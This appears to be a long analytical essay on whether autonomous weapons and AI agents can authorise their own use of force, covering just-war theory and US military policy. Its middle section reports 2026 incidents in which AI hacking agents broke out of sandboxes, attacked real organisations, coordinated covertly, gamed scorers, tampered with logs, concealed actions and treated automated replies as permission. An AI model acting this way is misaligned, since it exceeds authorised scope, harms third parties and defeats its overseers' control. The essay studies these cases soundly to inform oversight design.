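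One possible objection to the third premise is that designers can split a machine into one program that proposes attacks and another that can block them. Arkin's ethical governor blocks attacks in this way, but it applies only constraints that people have written. If it could write its own, the split would add a second program without adding anyone who could answer for the result.

### Can a machine infer permission from the commander's intent?

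Soldiers often act without explicit permission for each step. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. Commanders do this because plans go wrong quickly in battle and people on the spot often know more than headquarters.

Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge so that enemy tanks cannot cross a river. The tanks turn towards a ford two kilometres upstream, and the radio has failed. The lieutenant moves the platoon to the ford and fires on the tanks. Nobody had mentioned the ford, but the commander would probably be pleased. If soldiers may infer permission this way, it seems unfair to say that the planner authorised itself when it attacked the railway bridge.

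The comparison supports less than it appears to, because the lieutenant inferred only a new task from the commander's purpose. The authority to fire on enemy tanks came from the ROE, which applied at both the ford and the bridge. If the ROE reserved attacks on dams to a general, the lieutenant could not blow up a dam to flood the ford, even if doing so served the commander's purpose. Mission command gives subordinates wide freedom over method but does not let them remove limits on force.

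A commander can grant permission without listing every attack, so a machine that acts on an implied permission has not necessarily authorised itself. The authority still comes from the commander, as the first premise requires, as long as the commander meant to give the machine that freedom.

Whether a commander should give a machine authority to use force is a separate question. A commander trusts a lieutenant after they have trained together, and can question or dismiss the lieutenant afterwards. The French committee defines delegation as assigning "a clearly determined part" of a commander's authority to a lower commander, and refers to assigning machines tasks rather than authority. It accepts that lower levels of command should keep some freedom when they use partially autonomous weapons, but expects senior officers to want more control because the technology is complex.

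A commander might reasonably let software choose a route, an altitude or the order in which it attacks listed targets, because trials can show how it makes those choices. Letting software infer new targets would be much harder to justify, because the commander would need to know that it interprets a purpose as an officer would, including in situations that no trial has covered.

### Can a designer's earlier choice count as permission?

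Another reply is that a machine never authorises itself, because a person wrote its software. The French committee comes close to this position when it writes that human beings define all of a system's rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". It also reports that some experts consider a machine that can modify its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a human must have programmed that ability.

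Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that designers can build appropriate levels of human oversight and control into a weapon. He stresses that humans write the algorithms.

Even if every action a system takes traces back to a programmer, that does not show that anyone authorised the action. A programmer also wrote the error that makes a drone attack buses. If writing the code were enough to authorise its results, the results of every software fault would be authorised.

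An earlier choice can authorise an attack only if someone entitled to authorise attacks made that choice or knowingly adopted the designer's. That person must also have known what event would trigger the permission and what attacks it would allow. A commander who approves ten minutes of unsupervised hunting on one road if the link fails has made a decision about those attacks. A designer who installs a program that keeps learning has chosen how the drone will change, but may have no idea what it will treat as a target in a month.

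Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while a weapon is in use. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch approach for allowing a weapon "humanly unrestrained autonomy" after deployment, which they consider especially troubling among civilians. But they accept that milder forms of control may be enough for certain defensive weapons and for very limited environments.

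These objections are about how much control people should keep and do not show that the commander's earlier choice has no authority. A commander may have properly authorised an unsupervised search that was still unwise or unlawful. Amoroso and Tamburrini are probably right that the answer depends on the setting, since an earlier choice is much easier to defend for a ship's gun facing missiles than for a week-long search of a city.

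### Can a machine take a country to war?

Starting a war requires a different kind of authority from attacking a lorry. In *The Automation of Authority*, Donovan Phillips (2021) tests autonomous weapons against the traditional principles for starting a just war: just cause, right intention, legitimate authority, last resort, a reasonable chance of success and proportionality. He concludes that a war begun by a machine conflicts above all with legitimate authority.

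His argument applies only to weapons that a state has deployed in peacetime, without a set objective, and left to decide when, where and whom to fight. It does not cover troops who send out an autonomous weapon in a war that has already begun. It therefore has little to do with most weapons now in service. The Soviet Perimeter system comes closer to fitting the argument, but people appear to have kept the final decision to launch.

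Phillips first rejects Heather Roff's argument that a state planning to use autonomous weapons cannot fight even a defensive war proportionately. If an invader first meets only machines, she argued, it has damaged property but harmed nobody, and that does not justify a lethal response. She also thought autonomous weapons would embitter the enemy, making peace harder, and set off an arms race that made war more likely.

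Phillips replies that the defending state is protecting its territory as well as its machines. He adds that an enemy may resent any military advantage, and that states must still try peaceful means before fighting. He also claims that abuses will be rare because the states able to build such weapons are stable democracies with strong oversight. That claim looks much weaker now. Deptula writes that Russia and China have made progress with such weapons, and evidence from Zaporizhzhia suggests Russia may already have used one against a city.

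To test legitimate authority, Phillips imagines a case that favours the machine as much as possible and asks who went to war in it. A system monitors armed groups around the world and finds an imminent threat in data that no human could have read in time. The threat is real, and the system correctly determines that diplomacy cannot stop it. The system attacks, spares civilians as far as possible and captures some of the fighters. It may notify the government, but too late for anyone to change its course.

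On the common view, only a legitimate authority, usually a state that represents its citizens, can begin a just war. In the imagined case, no one in government decided to fight this group. Phillips concludes that the state did not will the fight, and that an autonomous weapon cannot itself be a legitimate authority.

A state may be responsible for an attack it did not authorise, such as one by a soldier who exceeds orders. Phillips acknowledges that international law can treat the conduct of bodies acting for a state as the state's own. That helps to establish who must answer for an autonomous system's attack, but it does not show that the state authorised the attack by deploying the system.

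Phillips's first answer to the objection is less convincing. He says that supporters of these weapons want them to enforce justice impartially, not to carry out a nation's political will. That is true of the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, whom he quotes, but a government could deploy such a weapon simply to protect its own interests.

His second answer is better. It draws on Yitzhak Benbaji's account of legitimate authority, under which both the people in whose name a state fights and the people the war is meant to benefit must be able to veto it. If Kuwaitis had opposed the Gulf War, for example, that would have suggested that the United States was wrong to fight it for them. These vetoes help expose unjust wars, and in the imagined case neither group can use one.

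However, the lack of a veto comes from how Phillips sets up the case. He says the government cannot change the system's course because the system is autonomous, but designers can give an autonomous weapon an abort command. Citizens also rarely get to veto a president's surprise raid. A parliament could debate and forbid the system before deployment, which would be a veto of sorts. Phillips therefore goes too far in claiming that fully autonomous weapons *necessarily* violate the principle.

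His argument is strongest when nobody knows the enemy in advance. Citizens can judge a plan to intercept missiles from a named country, but they can hardly veto a war against a group that nobody has yet identified, for reasons that will exist only in the system's data.

Phillips also considers dropping the requirement of legitimate authority. If a war meets every other condition, it might not matter who starts it, and he finds it hard to imagine a competent machine starting the Iraq War. He does not settle the question. One difficulty is that the other conditions also depend on political choices. Whether force is a last resort depends partly on what the government is willing to offer in negotiations, and software cannot decide that for the government.

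Governments may face a limited version of this problem fairly soon. In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that states may come to see automated force as necessary against hypersonic missiles and other very fast attacks. Using it could effectively delegate the decision to start a war, so she says states should first check whether their laws allow a leader to do that. *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), a collection of policy briefs from the Australian National University, links displacing human judgement in such decisions to the risk of unintended escalation.

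A legislature could allow a system to shoot down incoming missiles but require a human decision before anyone strikes the launchers. If the alarm is false, an interceptor will probably hit nothing, while a strike on the launchers could kill their crews and start a war.

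## Do current AI agents stay within the permission they are given?

Armed forces rarely publish what their autonomous weapons do, let alone how often one exceeds its permission. The best public evidence comes from AI agents that attack computer systems. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or visiting websites, and work through a task in many steps without waiting for a person. During tests in 2026, several agents that were supposed to attack only practice targets broke into the systems of real organisations.

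These cases are relevant to systems that receive a goal and a limit in words, such as planning software told to stop enemy supplies by attacking only lorries. They can show whether a written limit holds when the easiest way to reach the goal would break it. A Harpy cannot reinterpret an order in this way, because it only matches radar signals to a stored profile. Breaking into a company's database is also not armed force, and the cases provide no failure rate for any weapon.

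An agent may exceed its permission because nobody stated the limit clearly, because it treats a real target as part of an exercise, or because it disregards a limit stated in its instructions. Only the last resembles self-authorisation, in which a system widens its own permission without approval from someone entitled to give it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of several models on ExploitGym. It permitted each agent to work on its task inside a separate sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around the controls and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research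 model did most of the damage.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the hack.

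Early accounts, such as one by Fortune (2026), suggested that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. According to METR's later reconstruction, they attacked mainly to find out how the program that scored the test worked. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. On either account, the agents attacked an outside company while trying to get the score they had been set to pursue.

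The agents probably disregarded a limit, although a barrier is not quite the same as an order, and software that gets past one may have no instruction to stay inside. But the agents had to defeat controls whose purpose was fairly obvious, and at least one of them called another's conduct malicious and took no part, so the limit could be recognised during the test. The participation of other agents did not give any of them authority that OpenAI had not granted.

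The evidence has gaps. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, so the logs alone are not enough to determine what every agent did. Fortune reports that OpenAI also restricted the investigation to a short period around the attack. That excluded May, when the behaviour first emerged, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs between then and the attack.

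### Real companies taken for practice targets

The attack led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model had permission to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It was told that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

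The three models responded differently when signs emerged that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
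- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic first treated the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first review had missed. This incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. In September, after experiments on the first three incidents, the company changed its assessment. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote.

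Unclear limits still seem to explain most of the Opus 4.7 case. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope, and in its reasoning the model treated the real company as a permitted target because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

Mythos 5 is harder to excuse because it could read the evidence correctly. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only about 1%. Once it had started on a plan, it usually found a reason to call the internet a simulation.

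Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck. In most of Anthropic's replays it carried on.

Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 run with an added message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The effect depended heavily on how recently the message had appeared:

| Model turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
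| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder at all | 0% |

If a language model in a weapon behaved like this, a limit in the order issued at 02:00 might have lost much of its effect by 02:10. Repeating the limit just before each attack would help, but the model failed to follow even the most recent reminder in one replay out of ten. This is a good reason to put fixed boundaries in a separate checker that can block an attack regardless of the model's reasoning.

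### An internet connection without rules

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

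Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left messages and accounts online for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used them, so the failures were not independent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

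AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary. The agents acted as if anything the instructions did not forbid was allowed, which is the reverse of the Sanremo Handbook's default for commanders.

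A misunderstanding about the internet does not explain all of the agents' behaviour. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It may have been concealing what it had done, or playing a hacker in what it took for an exercise. AISI calls its own evidence on this mixed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents went beyond what was permitted even in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

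### Tests that stated the limit

In September, AISI published a test that removed much of this doubt. AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with no live systems and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

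AISI then changed the instructions to confine the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target elsewhere on the internet, which is the clearest example of an agent disregarding a stated limit. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra sometimes justified its actions by saying that the attack was harmless or that nothing prohibited it.

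Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. No person had made any decision, and the reply did not mention the attack or change the scope, so it did not hand over the decision as the same answer from a person arguably would. A weapon that can request wider limits should therefore treat only a specific answer from an authorised person as approval, since an automatic acknowledgement could be more dangerous than no reply.

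OpenAI ranks the two newer models the other way round, saying that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes figures from OpenAI's own tests, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results may be right, since the two organisations tested the models in different situations. A good record in one kind of mission may reveal little about how a model will behave in another.

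A score of 0% also depends on the number of runs. An agent that breaks its limits in 3% of missions would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent runs without a single breach:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The same agent would be expected to exceed its permission about 30 times in 1,000 missions.

In October, AISI returned to the July incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated it in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. They report similar results in other models from more than one company, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. In one experiment, they edited the summary from which the model continued its work to describe the target as a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks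 did not fall, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

This seems to conflict with one of Anthropic's findings. When Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that a system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the malicious package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The experiments used different incidents and put the information in different places, which may explain the conflicting results. Relying on the more favourable result would be unsafe.

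The October study also makes it hard to tell a mistake from a disregarded limit. The Indian Express reports that Mythos 5's faulty justifications always concluded that real targets were simulated. Ordinary errors should sometimes make an agent hold back when it could have gone ahead. If a drone's software resolved every doubt about a vehicle in favour of attacking, the drone would attack many vehicles outside its list of permitted targets, even though nobody had changed the list.

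### The shelved model and newer results

In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision does not show how often the model failed or in what kind of task. But it makes the earlier incidents harder to dismiss as quirks of one outside tester, because here the developer found the problem itself and had a strong commercial reason to release the model.

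Sources other than the laboratories have also reported incidents. The Australian prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files.

Some newer models do better, although the evidence comes from simulations. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

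In AISI's most recent result, from December, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, taking a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but needed a median of 42.6 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had asked for the attack, so the test measures skill and provides no evidence that either Astra model exceeds its permission. The result is still relevant because more capable agents are harder to confine, so more depends on whether they respect their limits.

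### How much do the test conditions explain?

The most common objection is that the testers removed the safeguards, so the result should not have surprised them. The programmer Simon Willison said that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" in the July incident while running models with their safety filters off. Anthropic says that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. This is a strong reason not to expect ordinary users' agents to behave the same way.

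The filters are less reassuring for weapons because they block hacking in general, whoever has approved it. Armed forces could not install an equivalent filter on a weapon, because attacking is its purpose. They would need one that could tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones, which is the judgement the agents got wrong. One of Anthropic's monitors, which looks for sabotage and recklessness after the event, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

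The tests can also be criticised for encouraging violations, but military missions share the features at issue. The tests asked agents to break into things, sometimes with no permitted way to succeed. AISI reported an earlier case in which a model facing an accidentally unsolvable challenge ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. Realistic practice targets also gave the models some reason to treat a real company as fictional. Military missions likewise involve attacks, troops train on realistic mock targets, and a munition may find no permitted radar in its search area. An agent given an impossible task should stop or ask, and one that widens its search instead is unsuitable for this kind of work.

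The breaches may also be very rare, at six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But in a great many of those runs the agent had no particular reason to leave the exercise, or no open route to a real target, so the figure is weak evidence of how agents behave when they have the opportunity. The much higher rates come from tests designed to provide that opportunity, but researchers chose the situations in those tests because agents had already failed in them. Neither the low rate nor the higher ones are a reasonable estimate of how often agents would exceed their permission on a military mission.

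A model that detects signs of a simulation may behave differently. If it attacks because it has concluded that nobody can be hurt, the result may overstate the danger outside the test. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 drew the same conclusion, on invalid grounds, about real people.

These objections weaken any estimate of how often agents exceed their limits, but tests by different organisations, with models from more than one developer, still show that some of the most capable agents have gone beyond stated limits while pursuing an assigned goal.

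### Language models in simulated wars

War games bring language models closer to decisions about force, but most test judgement rather than obedience. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from a fixed list of 27 actions, ranging from peaceful talks to a nuclear strike. They tested five models in three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five sometimes escalated in hard-to-predict ways, and arms races developed, but nuclear strikes were rare. The least predictable model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual safety training.

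Those models are long out of date, and the study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models that simulated their teams. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, and the two did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models sometimes reduced the level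 of violence, but never chose any of the eight options that involved conceding.

Payne's result has attracted attention as a warning about AI and nuclear weapons. It is a reason not to let a language model decide whether to escalate, but it does not show a model exceeding its permission, because the players had the authority of national leaders and nuclear use was on the list of moves. In a real chain of command, a planning agent would have that authority only if somebody had granted it.

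The design may also have encouraged escalation, because the games rewarded territorial gains and simulated leaders lose nothing when a simulated city is destroyed. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Commanders also work to deadlines, so this finding may be more useful than the 95% figure. It suggests that a model's restraint in an untimed trial is poor evidence of how it will behave under a deadline.

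*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Toby Drinkall, 2025) instead examined the choice of targets in 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged about 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 about 0.9. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. The study is closer to a test of limits, because the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects whatever a government's policy. But a model that picks a power station may have misjudged the station's military role rather than disregarded the rule.

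### Tests with written rules of engagement

Very few public tests give a model written rules and check whether it follows them. Solanki and colleagues' simulated checkpoint is one, but it was very small and mainly covered moving machines rather than firing. No published test appears to give current frontier models a full set of ROE and a mission they can complete only by breaking them.

Such a test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could run each mission in two versions, one with a permitted target in the search area and one without. They could also vary how much time passes between the model last receiving the rules and making its decision, and whether anyone answers its requests for wider limits. If the model broke the rules only when there was no permitted target, the cause would probably be pressure to finish the mission rather than confusion about the rules. Researchers would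 also need a version in which the correct action is to attack, because a model that always held fire would never break a limit but would be useless as a weapon.

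## Who may grant the permission, and who answers for its use?

Software that might not follow a written limit needs people with authority over it to set that limit and answer for the results. In the US armed forces, senior Pentagon officials approve the weapon, and commanders then decide under the rules of engagement (ROE) whether to attack with it. A commander with full authority to attack a target still may not use a weapon that lacks the required senior approval.

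The AI agents that broke into real companies would not have to pass the first of these steps, because the Department of Defense excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities" from Directive 3000.09. It also excludes mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Other rules cover US cyber operations, but the kind of system whose breaches of permission are best documented publicly does not go through the review that an armed drone does.

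### Who approves the weapon

Three officials must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before the forces can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers and military staff advises them.

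At the first review, the officials examine the design and plans. They check whether people will be able to exercise judgement over the use of force, whether the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and whether a preliminary legal review is complete. By the second review, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The department must also have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

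Monitoring may be the hardest of these to deliver, as the Government Accountability Office's survey of Pentagon AI projects suggested.

Most semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a beam that stalls an engine. Somebody must record the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding, but the decision to exempt a weapon gets less scrutiny than the weapon would get in a senior review. Just Security points out that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, and that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. An office in a hurry to field a weapon has a similar incentive to describe it in terms that avoid the review.

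Once an exempt weapon is in the field, senior field commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies it outside its exemption without specific approval. For example, a commander may not switch on a drone's dormant mode for choosing its own targets merely because the ROE allow attacks on those targets.

Any one of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy defence secretary for the urgent-need waiver. The directive sets no expiry date for the waiver and does not require the department to publish its approvals. According to Just Security, the directive is most naturally read to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and there are no known reports to the contrary. However, the directive does not ban such weapons and explains how to get one approved, so whether one is in service depends on decisions that outsiders cannot see.

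### Why human judgement need not mean approving each attack

The reviewers' main test is whether the weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also lets officials approve weapons that attack without further intervention, so the test cannot require an operator to approve each attack.

A commander can exercise judgement over the use of force in advance, by deciding whether to launch the weapon, where it may search and what it may attack. How much judgement is appropriate depends on the circumstances. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase about appropriate judgement was deliberately vague for this reason. There is no time for approval when a ship's gun faces missiles, but there probably is when a drone searches a town.

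The test is vague, which makes it hard to fail. Suppose a drone will search one valley for 20 minutes with nobody watching. One reviewer thinks the commander's knowledge of the valley is enough, and another wants live video and an abort button. The text supports either view. A flexible standard is still defensible because it can also cover the ship's gun, but the result then depends heavily on who the reviewers are and how much time they have.

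### A doctrine in which AI initiates actions

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, which is unclassified, but Bloomberg reviewed it and reported the changes in June, in an article that NDTV republished. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions as current practice and "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a future development. It also states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

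The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement about the present is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns the future. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects and fires at missiles. The second claim therefore holds only if the Pentagon does not count the gun's software as AI. The Pentagon also did not say which decisions are critical. It might count activating a drone as a critical decision but treat each of the drone's later attacks as mere execution.

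Doctrine guides planning but does not approve weapons or give anyone engagement authority. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that starts an attack while a person monitors it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it would need senior review unless it qualified for one of the defensive exemptions. The new chapter therefore describes something the directive already permits, but planners now have official encouragement to prepare for it.

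A person monitoring software may also be unable to examine everything it does. If the software initiates 30 actions an hour and each takes three minutes to examine, one person can examine only 20. The other ten go ahead unexamined unless the software waits for review, and then the person is doing more than monitoring. Adding a second person would provide enough time to examine all 30 actions, but it would not change what either person can see.

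The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. It also holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use, and for compliance with the law of war and the ROE. Commanders therefore keep the same responsibility, but may have less time and information to exercise it.

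### The June memorandum and the missing directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 to ensure that the forces adopt AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals* through whom authority, direction and control pass. On that definition, software cannot be part of the chain, so one AI agent's approval of another's strike adds no authority.

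The memorandum is less clear about what an AI system must do to respect the chain of command. This could mean that the system stays within its orders, or that no outside company can override a commander's orders to it. The rest of the memorandum gives more attention to the risk of outside override. Its definition of "controllability" helps with the risk that a system exceeds its orders, since it covers the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But the memorandum does not require anyone to approve individual attacks, and a commander might take "corrective action" only after the first wrong attack.

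The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reads the memorandum as placing accountability for military AI within the chain of command, not with outside regulators (*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). This describes the general approach correctly, but the clause headed "Accountability" makes commanders answerable for obligations about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It adds nothing on unlawful or unauthorised attacks, which existing law and the current directive have to cover. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

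The Pentagon had not published an updated directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Outsiders, including most suppliers, can still consult only the 2023 version.

The White House also ordered an annual review, which could help the rules keep up with the technology. The previous revision took more than ten years. But several years may pass between a weapon's two approvals, and its developers could now face three or four versions of the directive in that time. Reviewers would have to decide whether a design that satisfied the old version must also meet the new one.

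### What the Senate committee proposed

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive, and a deputy can waive part of it. Congress could make the requirements harder to remove by putting them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

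The draft keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgement but says more about what it demands. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and give them enough data to do so
- include a way to intervene or terminate
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with the ROE, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy.

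It would also write the existing review into law and ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

Read strictly, the first three requirements would exclude a munition like the Harpy, which nobody can supervise or recall after launch. To allow such munitions, a drafter would have to specify that a preset time limit counts as a means of termination. Records would also be hard to preserve, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, and under jamming it cannot transmit the data first. Its owners could still keep the software version, the target profile and the settings at the control station. Those would help an investigator establish what the commander had permitted, but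 not what the camera saw in the last ten seconds.

The committee also proposed a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because attacks that hit the wrong target are hopefully too rare to teach much on their own. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

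These provisions bind the Pentagon only if both chambers keep them in the final act.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The same committee draft would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced his own version, Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September, and each service is to set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

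The memo describes the command's mission mainly as building and sustaining cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers. It does not give the command authority over attacks, so that authority would presumably stay with the commanders who run operations. But a body that buys the drones, trains the crews and writes the tactics can still shape what those commanders can permit. If it buys 10,000 drones with no radio link, field commanders cannot require live supervision of them.

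Creating a new unified command requires legislation. The officials in charge of the project wrote that, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only powers he already holds, so the command's scope may depend on what Congress decides.

### May a supplier withhold uses of its model?

The chain of command rests on the assumption that the people in it control their weapons. But a company that supplies an AI model may have trained it to refuse certain tasks, and may be able to change it later. A supplier's control over its model became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the armed forces had used since 2024.

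Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use". When Anthropic did not agree, Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that the company was a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal from the department's systems within 180 days. Contractors could not use its products in their work for the department either.

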